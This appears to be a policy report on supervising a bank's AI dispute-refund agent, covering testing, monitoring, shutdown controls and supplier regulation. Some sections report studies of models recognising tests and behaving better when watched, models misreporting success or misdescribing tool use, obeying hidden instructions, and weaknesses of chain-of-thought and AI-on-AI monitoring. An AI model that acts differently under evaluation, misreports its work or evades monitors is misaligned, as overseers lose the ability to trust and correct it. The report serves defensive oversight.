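Each new version of the model then weakens the evidence the bank has collected, without making it worthless. In a study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed old conversations using a new model, GPT-5.4, to forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. For 11 of the 20, the forecast was more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue, so the old rates were nearly as good a guide overall. But when only the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 were counted, the replay method did better on eight of 11.

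New versions can also have new faults. GPT-5.1 began using a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI could not have predicted this from its previous model's errors. A bank can reasonably use the old version's error rate as a first estimate for the new one, but it should check fresh cases before relying on that estimate, and read some of them for new kinds of mistakes.

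### Models that recognise tests

An examiner's test cases are useful only if the agent handles them as it handles real ones. Recent models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 records, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test. The score was roughly the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work.

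Li and colleagues then tried 12 newer models on 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model did better than its older ones. Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

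In these experiments the researchers asked the models directly, and models raise the subject less often on their own. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 27% of one group of alignment tests and 1.2% of another. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without writing it down. So searching the refund agent's traces for the word "test" is not enough for an examiner to tell whether the agent was aware of being tested.

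It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing this recognition sometimes increased misbehaviour, which suggests that test results can be too favourable. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported a similar pattern in work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting on it, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

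A possible explanation is that the model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than knowing it is a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. If tested with a forged receipt, the refund agent might likewise assume the test is of its helpfulness and pay a claim that it would refuse from a real customer.

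Newer models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share only fell from 57% to 53%. The added sentence partly gave away the purpose of the test, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

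Anthropic has also looked for the effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged recognition of a test to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. An examiner would need to know this to correct a test result, because the error could be in either direction. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

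### Tidying up before the examiner arrives

Supervisors have met a version of this problem in banks, which sometimes make their accounts look safer just before a reporting date and then return to normal, a practice known as window dressing. Before it failed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter by recording short-term borrowing as sales. Its published accounts then showed less debt than it had carried a few days earlier. One remedy is to average over the whole quarter, as US rules require when large banks' capital is compared with their total assets.

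Lehman's staff knew the date and meant to mislead, but a model may behave differently in a test without any motive, because of small differences in the input. The refund agent's bank could also engage in window dressing. It might assign extra employees to check the agent's decisions during an examination, or add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to be especially careful. The examiner can look for this by comparing the instructions, staffing and refusal rate during the examination with those of the months before and after. As with Lehman's accounts, figures for the whole period are harder to manipulate than figures for one day.

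### Getting evidence from real work

If a model can recognise tests, the simplest solution is to study its real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. A bank examiner can similarly study disputes the refund agent has already decided.

A new version of the agent has done no real work to study yet, but the bank can replay old disputes with it. Williams and colleagues used this method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They took real conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Forecasts based on the replays were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and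 the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI warns that its replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The refund agent's bank would need ten months to collect 200,000 disputes.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a conversation, because the agent uses tools and the replay must not send real money. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools. When a third model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the second model had the original record, the relevant files and examples of real tool responses. The refund agent's tools are simpler, but the bank has to show the agent the payment records as they stood on the day of the dispute. Otherwise the agent might see that the hotel returned the money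 a week later, and refuse a refund that was correct at the time.

Bank examiners can demand the bank's actual disputes, which gives them an advantage over outside researchers who have only public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations instead of OpenAI's own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Real disputes may not include the attack or mistake that worries the examiner most, so unannounced tests are also useful. The bank could open a few ordinary-looking customer accounts, build up several months of purchases from a merchant account it controls, and then submit disputes through the usual channel. The disputes department should not know which disputes are tests. A day-old account with one purchase and a perfectly written complaint would be easy to spot. The bank should run only a few tests and keep a sealed list of them so that it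 can reverse the payments and leave the tests out of its complaint figures.

The bank can also run the agent in parallel with its staff, as JPMorgan Chase normally did with old and new risk models. For some weeks, employees and the agent decide the same disputes separately, and only the employees' decisions take effect. Suppose both decide 1,000 disputes, and the employees are wrong 3% of the time and the agent 1%. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 39 disputes, which a third person could review in ten hours. Most of the disagreements would come from employees' mistakes, so the bank should not assume the employees' decisions are correct. The employees must not see the agent's decision before making their own, because they may just accept it.

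None of this will rule out a rare and expensive failure. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, only prevention works, because detection comes too late. Their proof assumes that no review can stop the action in time, so the conclusion is not very surprising, but the assumption often holds for money sent to a fraudster. A daily cap on the agent's total refunds is preventive in this sense, and the bank can set it without knowing the error rate.

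Limits on individual refunds can also make up for a lack of evidence. Suppose the bank wants to be reasonably confident that ordinary mistakes will cost less than $100,000 a month. After 60 clean cases there could still be 970 mistakes a month, so the limit should be about $100. After 300 clean cases there could be 200, and the bank could restore the $500 limit. If the cases came in groups, the bank should count effective cases instead. An examiner could ask for a schedule like this before the next model change, while nobody is in a hurry to raise the limit.

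A cap on refunds does not help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, and it could hurt more of them if the agent refuses every dispute after reaching the cap. The bank should send disputes to employees at that point instead. It could also cap refusals. The agent normally refuses about 130 disputes a day, so the bank might let it refuse up to 200 and have employees decide the rest.

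## Monitoring an agent in use

A cap limits the damage an agent can do, but somebody still has to notice when the agent reaches it and find out why. Banks call this ongoing monitoring and continue it for as long as a model is in use.

### How a bank monitors a model

A bank chooses a few indicators, sets a threshold for each, and decides in advance who must act when an indicator crosses its threshold. For a car-loan model, one indicator might be the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. If that share is normally 1%, the bank might alert the lending manager at 1.5% and the risk function at 2%. Escalation, or passing a problem up the chain, is useful only if someone on the chain has the authority to restrict the model.

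The bank also counts overrides, the cases in which a loan officer rejects the model's answer. SR 11-7, issued by US agencies, said that a high override rate was often a sign that a model needed revision. A rate near zero should also be investigated, since the officers may have stopped checking the model's answers. Validators periodically review the indicators themselves, because customers and products change.

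For an agent, the bank needs a record of each case as well as these figures. In January 2026, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned that agents may exceed their intended authority and that their multi-step decisions can be hard to reconstruct, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026).

### What a trace must record

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews research on AI agents that trade securities and lists ten things a firm needs to record about them. None of the studies recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They included the agent's own reasoning most often, and outside records and repeat runs least often. The table applies the list to the invented refund agent.

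| What to record | In the hotel guest's $180 dispute |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and stated confidence | The agent's written reasons for paying |
| Inputs, with times | Her message and cancellation email, and when each arrived |
| Model version and settings | The version and instructions in use that day |
| Messages between agents | What a helper reported about the hotel's cancellation policy |
| Results over time | Whether similar refunds later proved correct |
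| Memory | Anything the agent had stored about this hotel, and when |
| Link between action and authority | The rule and limit under which the agent paid |
| Human intervention | Who approved, changed or stopped the decision, and why |
| Outside records | The card network's record of the charge and of any refund by the hotel |
| Repeat run | Whether the agent reaches the same decision again from the same inputs |

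An agent's action has to be traceable to whoever gave the agent its authority. For payments that agents start, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) calls for a record of who authorised the action and what mandate constrained it. If the refund agent pays $480, the reviewer should be able to find the person who set its $500 limit.

An agent's memory is easy to overlook. If the agent stores a false note that a certain hotel never honours cancellations, the note could affect every later dispute with that hotel. Unless the trace shows which cases used the note, the bank has to recheck all of those disputes. Failures are even harder to trace in groups of agents. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

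The payment system, the document store and the mail system should each log what the agent does in them, under the dispute's number, and the agent's account should have no permission to change those logs. The agent might note that it checked whether the hotel had already returned the money, when the payment system's log contains no such query. The bank would never discover this if the agent's notes were its only record.

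### Measures and alerts

The levels in the next table are invented. The first alert goes to the disputes manager on duty, who must look at the cases that day. The second also goes to the risk function, which can lower the agent's limits or stop it.

| Measure | Usual level | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes refunded, daily | 70% | Below 65% or above 75% | Below 60% or above 80% |
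| Disputes refused, daily | 20% | Below 15% or above 25% | Below 10% or above 30% |
| Refunds the bank later reverses, weekly | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Requests the payment system rejects as faulty, such as duplicates, daily | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Attempts beyond the agent's permissions | None | One | Three in a day, or any attempt to open another customer's records |
| Reviewed decisions that employees override, monthly | 3% | Below 1% or above 5% | Above 10% |

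The daily refusal band extends three standard deviations either side of the average. The agent handles about 667 disputes a day. If each has a 20% chance of refusal, the average is 133 refusals, with a standard deviation of √(667 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 10. This gives a band of roughly 15% to 25%. If the disputes were independent, the refusal rate would fall outside the band by chance about one day in 370.

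A band of two standard deviations would produce a false alarm about one day in 22. A bank that tracked ten measures this tightly would have a false alarm nearly every other day, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Real disputes come in groups, so their numbers vary more than this formula assumes, and the bank should adjust the bands to its own history.

A wide daily band misses slow changes. A rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 22% adds only 13 refusals a day, which is within the band. Over a month it adds about 400, roughly seven times the monthly standard deviation. The bank therefore needs a monthly band as well as a daily one.

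An average can also hide a serious problem for a small group. If 1,000 of the customers write in Spanish and the agent starts refusing 40% of their claims instead of 20%, the overall rate rises by just one percentage point. The bank should break the figures down by language, merchant, amount and model version.

A single attempt by the agent to exceed its permissions is enough to trigger an alert, even if the payment system blocks it and it does no direct harm. Either the agent has misunderstood its task or someone is trying to manipulate it, and the next attempt might reach a system with no programmed limit.

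The bank also needs a default action for alerts that nobody answers. It could suspend the agent's payments automatically if no one responds to a second alert within 30 minutes. At the usual volume, the agent would handle 14 disputes in that time and could pay out at most $7,000. Some alerts should also lead the bank to validate the agent again or report to the authorities.

### Human approval and the limits of attention

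If employees had to approve every decision, 20,000 cases a month at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about seven employees. Three minutes is long enough to read the message and glance at the attachments, but working out the right answer takes about fifteen. The bank would probably learn more if employees spent the same 1,000 hours deciding 4,000 of the cases from scratch.

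People also pay less attention when a machine is usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they did worse on the monitoring task than volunteers without it. They also followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

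Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the refund agent is wrong 1% of the time, an employee who reviews 20 cases an hour will see one mistake every five hours on average. If reviewers also missed 30% of mistakes, they would approve 60 of the 200 wrong decisions each month. Reading disputes differs from searching images, so the true figure could be quite different.

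The bank can measure how well reviewers catch the agent's mistakes by adding some decisions it knows to be wrong to their queue, and cancelling them before they take effect. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted mistakes, the bank can estimate that they catch roughly 70% of real ones. Airport security staff face a similar test when their scanners show them false images of weapons.

An examiner should also ask for evidence that reviews took place. Devin, in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, warns that human oversight may be "nominal rather than evidential" and wants firms to keep a record of what each review was based on. For the refund agent, this could mean logging which documents the reviewer opened and for how long.

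Financial firms have told the Bank of England that traditional controls are under strain, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) consulted on 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. Its consultation report favoured "human-in-command" oversight for agents, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. People would set and oversee the limits of an agent's autonomy but would not approve each decision.

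The FSB wanted stricter controls on agents that move money, especially customers' money. These included approval by one or two people for transactions above a threshold value, and an audit trail of every transaction. The refund agent's $500 limit is one such threshold.

One bank in the consultation report used its reviewers' time better. Its fraud agent proposed new rules for detecting fraud, drawing on a system that monitored more than 80 million signals a day. Employees approved every rule before it took effect, which is feasible because there are far fewer rules than transactions. The refund agent's bank could similarly require careful approval of every change to the agent's instructions and check only a sample of refunds.

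An employee who watches the agent also needs time to step in. If the bank pays refunds immediately, an employee who gets an alert can stop only later ones. Holding each refund for four hours would leave about 80 waiting at any moment, and the employee could cancel the suspicious ones, but honest customers would wait four hours longer.

### Testing the shutdown control

A shutdown control should cut off the agent's access, for instance by cancelling the login it uses for the payment system. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable because it may not follow the instruction, just as it may not follow a written refund limit.

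An examiner can test the stop control with disputes from the bank's own test accounts. The best time to stop the agent is when a dispute is at an awkward stage, such as just after the agent requests a payment, or after it pays but before it writes to the customer. The examiner asks the employee on duty, without warning, to stop the agent, and then checks the payment system's log for the agent's last action. Any helpers the agent started must stop too, including those with their own logins.

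The bank then has to find the unfinished work. The average number of cases in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. At 28 disputes an hour and six minutes each, the agent is actively working on about three. But if a tenth of all disputes wait three days for a hotel's reply, another 200 are open. If the list of these exists only in the agent's memory, nobody may notice them until the customers complain.

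Someone also has to check each payment that the agent requested but the payment system had not confirmed. An employee who guesses whether it went through may pay the customer twice or not at all.

Finally, employees have to take over the agent's work. The examiner can test this by giving employees ten interrupted cases to finish from the trace alone. Few banks could quickly find the thirty or so trained people needed to replace the agent, so the plan should specify which disputes come first, such as those near a legal deadline. When the agent restarts, it must recognise the cases that employees have settled, or it may pay out on them again.

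### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

People cannot read everything, so companies increasingly have a second AI system check the first. One advanced agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government.

In its June consultation, the FSB accepted this approach. It expected that banks would need AI systems to alert people when an agent drifts outside its limits as agents multiply, though institutions and individuals would remain accountable. The FSB released its final report, which also has 12 practices, on October 16, according to Lai (2026) in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

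IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has been more cautious. Its May 2026 supervisory toolkit covers agents but is non-binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The Asian Banker writes that IOSCO reported some of its members had experimented with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another. IOSCO then looked at firms' practices, including how they keep records of their AI systems, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

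A monitor could save the refund agent's bank a lot of work. If it caught 90% of the 200 wrong decisions each month and wrongly flagged 2% of the 19,800 correct ones, employees would receive 576 cases, 180 of them real mistakes. They could review all of these properly in 144 hours, instead of spending 1,000 hours on quick approvals.

A monitor is useful only if it catches mistakes the agent makes. Suppose the agent obeys 5% of the hidden instructions it receives, and the monitor misses 5% of them. If their failures are independent, one hidden instruction in 400 succeeds. If the monitor misses exactly the instructions the agent obeys, it adds no protection, and one in 20 succeeds.

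In a response to the FSB, MSP Advisory argues that if a few developers supply most models, banks across the financial sector could face "correlated failure of the control architecture" that is supposed to detect their agents' faults. It compares the AI monitors to a bank's human challengers who are formally independent but share the assumptions of the people who built the model. Devin raises the same concern, and wants firms to test AI-assisted oversight and keep enough evidence to reconstruct what that oversight did.

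The objection is a good reason not to rely on a single monitor, but the bank should still monitor the agent. It can choose a monitor from a different developer, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text. It can also use ordinary software for tasks that follow a fixed rule, such as adding up the payments on each dispute. An examiner should ask how the monitor performed on planted mistakes, and ask for new results whenever the agent's model or the monitor's model changes. If each model changes every six weeks, at different times, that is about 17 tests a year.

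### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can contain evidence that no other record has. For example, the refund agent might write that a cancellation email looks altered and then pay the claim anyway, while the payment log shows only an ordinary refund. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning alongside other methods, but warns that doing so misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

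The evidence has since weakened. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how AI oversight was likely to change, and AISI expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

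One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

Developers could also accidentally make the reasoning less informative, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that they consider how their decisions affect monitoring. For example, if they penalised a model for admitting to shortcuts, it might learn to take just as many without mentioning them. A bank could make a similar mistake without training the model if its engineers kept rewriting the agent's instructions until the reasoning traces contained nothing alarming.

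Most card disputes are probably easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so the refund agent may not need to write down much of what determines its decision. An examiner should follow up on a suspicious sentence in the reasoning because it may point to a real fault, but a page of sensible reasoning is much weaker evidence that there is no fault.

### Which records an examiner can rely on

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about agents much as an auditor would. The agent's own reasoning and confidence rank lowest, with internal logs of its actions next. Tests that repeat a decision or inspect the model rank higher, and confirmation from outside parties ranks highest. In their invented example, a trading agent reports buying 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. They recommend that nobody approve any stage of the work based only on the agent's account.

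For the refund agent, the examiner should start with the card network's records and the payment system's log, then look at the documents the agent opened, and read the agent's explanation last. If the agent wrote that the hotel had not returned the $180 but the card network's records show that it had, the examiner should trust the card network's records because the agent did not write them. Outside records can still have gaps and errors.

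They also show what happened better than they show why. To learn why, the examiner still needs altered test cases and an available model version to run them on.

Refusals are the hardest decisions to check this way because they leave no outside record. The examiner can compare the agent's letter with the customer's messages and the log of what the agent opened. If the documents do not support a reason given in the letter, an employee should decide the claim again.

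## Agents built on another company's model: third-party risk

A bank can log everything its agent does, but much of what determines the agent's behaviour happens at other companies. Third-party risk is the risk a firm takes on by relying on outside suppliers and their subcontractors. Supervisors' basic principle is that a bank remains responsible for the work it outsources. In the invented refund example, if the agent wrongly refuses the hotel guest's $180 claim, the bank has the same duty to correct the mistake whether the fault lay in its own instructions or in the developer's model.

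The bank may recover some of its losses from the developer, but probably not much. Suppose the developer charges 20 cents per dispute, or $48,000 a year, and the contract limits its liability to one year's fees. That limit is about a third of the $150,000 the agent is allowed to pay out each day.

### The life cycle of a supplier relationship

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which it issued with the OCC and the FDIC in 2023, divides a bank's dealings with a supplier into five stages:

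1. Planning. The bank works out why it wants an outside model, which customer data the model will receive, and how it could later move the work elsewhere.
2. Due diligence. Before signing, the bank checks the supplier's finances, experience, security and subcontractors, and whether the product suits this particular job.
3. Contract. The bank negotiates service levels, audit rights, limits on subcontracting, notice of significant changes and access for its supervisors.
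4. Monitoring. The bank checks that the supplier keeps its promises and that the risks have not changed.
5. Exit. The bank moves the work to another supplier, brings it in-house or stops doing it, and gets its data back.

The agencies want more rigorous work at every stage for "critical activities", such as those with significant effects on customers. They also include contingency plans in the planning stage, which makes sense because a bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

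A supplier may refuse to answer the bank's questions. The agencies accept this, but advise the bank to record what it could not find out, understand the resulting risk, and then seek other information, add controls or consider another supplier. If the developer won't disclose how it tests its model against forged receipts, the bank can test the agent with forged receipts itself or lower the refund limit from $500 to $50. If the file lists unanswered questions and the limit is still $500, the examiner should ask what the bank did about them.

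Suppliers often provide an auditor's report on their controls, called a SOC report, instead of answering questions directly. Such a report might show that the developer encrypts customers' data and restricts access to its systems, but the agent could still accept a forged receipt as real. The agencies tell banks to consider whether a report's scope fits the activity, and the scope often will not cover an agent's behaviour.

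In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results. These expectations don't cover agents, so the 2023 guidance on suppliers matters more for the refund agent than for a purchased credit model.

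### The plan to replace the 2023 guidance

On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a shorter replacement. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities. But the agencies would drop the lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring, let banks leave low-risk suppliers out of their inventories, and give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The comment period runs until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

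The proposal would also replace "critical activities" with "higher-risk" relationships, meaning those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. This definition suits a supplier whose computers might stop working better than it suits the refund agent's developer, whose model might start refusing twice as many valid claims without any outage. A bank could reasonably argue that this was not a disruption.

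Dropping the lists could also weaken banks in negotiations. *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups, 2026) reports on a roundtable whose participants included JPMorgan Chase, Anthropic and the bank software company Fiserv. Banks there said they cite the detail in the guidance as their authority when they ask suppliers for information, and they feared losing this leverage. Participants also complained that some examiners treat the same guidance as a checklist. The agencies could address both problems by keeping the detail as a reference for negotiations and training examiners not to use it as a checklist.

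### Four companies behind one refund

Suppose the bank built the refund agent with a software vendor's product. The product runs on a cloud company's computers and calls the developer's model. The hotel guest's message then passes through four companies.

| Company | What the bank can see | What the bank can change | What the bank can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Its instructions, permissions, traces and payment records | All of its own settings and limits | The whole agent, on simulated disputes |
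| Software vendor | Product documents, settings, perhaps a SOC report | The settings the vendor offers | How the product behaves, but not each hidden part |
| Cloud host | Service status and, usually, where the data is | Little, if the vendor holds the contract | Whether the bank can cope with an outage |
| Model developer | Published documents, version names and notices | The version, if the vendor passes on the choice | The model's answers, but not how training produced them |

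The software vendor is easy to overlook, but it may add its own instructions to the bank's or send apparently simple disputes to a cheaper model. If the bank tested the agent on one model and the vendor sent 70% of disputes to another, an untested model would decide 14,000 cases a month. The examiner should compare the model and version named in each trace with those in the validation file.

Service levels in contracts mostly cover availability. If the vendor, cloud host and developer each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three work together 99.7% of the time, leaving just over two hours of interruption a month, which would delay about 60 disputes. But an agent that refused every claim for a month could still meet all three availability targets. The bank could ask for a promise about accuracy, though the developer could fairly object that the bank's own instructions affect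 the result.

The bank may have no contract with the model's developer. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors report that banks can face legal obstacles even in asking to see a supplier's contracts with its subcontractors. They think banks should check how a supplier manages its subcontractors but should not have to supervise each one directly. That seems right for most subcontractors, but the developer of the refund agent's model supplies the part that reads the evidence and chooses between payment and refusal. The bank can still test the model without the developer's permission, because every simulated dispute runs through it.

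Bargaining power is a harder problem, because a customer worth $48,000 a year will usually have to accept the same standard terms as everyone else. The industry groups ask supervisors not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information that is "not commercially available". An examiner should not blame the bank for the developer's refusal, but the bank still chooses how much money the agent may pay out while its questions go unanswered. Newer vendors may fail to answer because they do not know what supervisors expect banks to ask. Participants at the roundtable found this was true of many, so a standard list of questions might help these vendors more than pressure would.

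### Whether US examiners could examine the developer

US supervisors can sometimes examine the work of a bank's supplier directly. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a federal banking agency examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. These include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. The bank must notify its agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

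Agencies have mostly used this power on companies that run banks' core systems, such as the software that records deposits and payments. They have occasionally used it on other kinds of companies. In 2019, for instance, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia.

The Act could plausibly reach part of what a model developer does. Reading a dispute and drafting a reply is clerical work, and the Act covers services a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", which may extend to a developer that deals only with the bank's vendor. But the power to examine covers only the service. An examiner could argue for access to information about how the developer handles the bank's data, its procedure for replacing versions and perhaps its tests of the version in use. It would be harder to argue that training was a service to the bank, because the developer trained the model for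 all its customers, possibly before this bank had signed up. The Act is much older than language models, and its wording does not settle the question.

US supervisors have recently paid more attention to suppliers, mainly the core providers of small banks. In *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025), the OCC asked community banks about their difficulties with contracts, due diligence and access to data. The American Bankers Association then urged the OCC to use the answers to modernise its examination of suppliers (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision*, 2026). In September 2026, the agencies announced closer supervision of core providers and complained that they sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists the announcement as a statement about certain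 services to community banks, so it does not extend to AI developers in general, though the agencies could make much the same complaint about them.

### The European Union's supplier rules

The EU's rules are binding, unlike the US guidance. DORA has applied since January 2025 and leaves a bank fully responsible for work it outsources. It covers digital services that a company supplies on an ongoing basis, which almost certainly includes a model that a bank reaches over the internet. If the refund agent belonged to an EU bank, the bank and its supervisors would follow these steps:

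1. The bank enters the contract in a register of its technology suppliers and marks whether it supports a "critical or important" function. Supervisors can demand the register.
2. Before signing, the bank assesses the supplier and considers whether it is becoming too dependent on one company, or on one it could not easily replace.
3. The bank puts certain terms in the contract, including a description of the service, the places where the supplier processes data, service levels and termination rights. For a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit, and provide for a transition period at the end.
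4. For such a function, the bank writes an exit plan and tests it.
5. EU authorities use the banks' registers to find suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and designate them as critical. One of the three European supervisory authorities then leads the oversight of each designated company.

DORA also has rules on reporting incidents, including those that start at a supplier.

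Handling disputed payments would count as an important function if "defective" handling would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial law. This wording fits an agent better than the US proposal's wording does, because an agent can be defective without interrupting anything.

The overseer of a critical provider can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A provider that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The provider may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but as a last resort national supervisors can make banks suspend or stop using its service.

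The authorities' first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software companies Oracle and SAP, and IBM. It also included suppliers of financial data (Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk), telecommunications companies (Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange) and data centre companies (Equinix and InterXion). The other six were Accenture, Capgemini, FIS, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the list had no company whose main business is developing them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities revise the list every year.

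One likely reason is that few banks had given agents important work when they filled in the registers behind that list. Another is that a bank may reach a developer's model through a cloud company, which then appears as its direct supplier. Although participants at the American roundtable criticised DORA as too prescriptive, particularly about subcontractors, the subcontractor entries may be the most informative part of the register for AI. Twenty banks might list twenty different software vendors, and only the entries for those vendors' own suppliers would show that all twenty agents run on the same model.

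### The United Kingdom's critical third parties

In the UK, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the services the supplier provides to financial firms. Their rules took effect in January 2025 and require a designated supplier to identify what its services depend on, manage changes to them, test its resilience and plan for the end of a service. Unlike the EU's overseers, the British regulators can give a designated supplier binding directions.

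These powers have no effect until the Treasury designates a company. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services interrupted services at several British banks, including Lloyds. By January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any, and a House of Commons committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

The British and EU rules are mainly about keeping services running. A developer could have excellent backup systems and still release a version of its model that misreads cancellation dates. The British requirement to manage changes may be the most useful for agents, since a regulator could ask how the developer decides a new version is fit to replace the old one.

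### Fixed versions and notice of changes

Without waiting for designation, a bank could seek more control over changes through a contract that keeps a named version of the model available for six months. The refund agent would then change twice a year instead of eight or nine times, and each version would handle 120,000 disputes instead of 28,000. Validators would have time to finish their work, and most complaints about a version would arrive while it was still in use.

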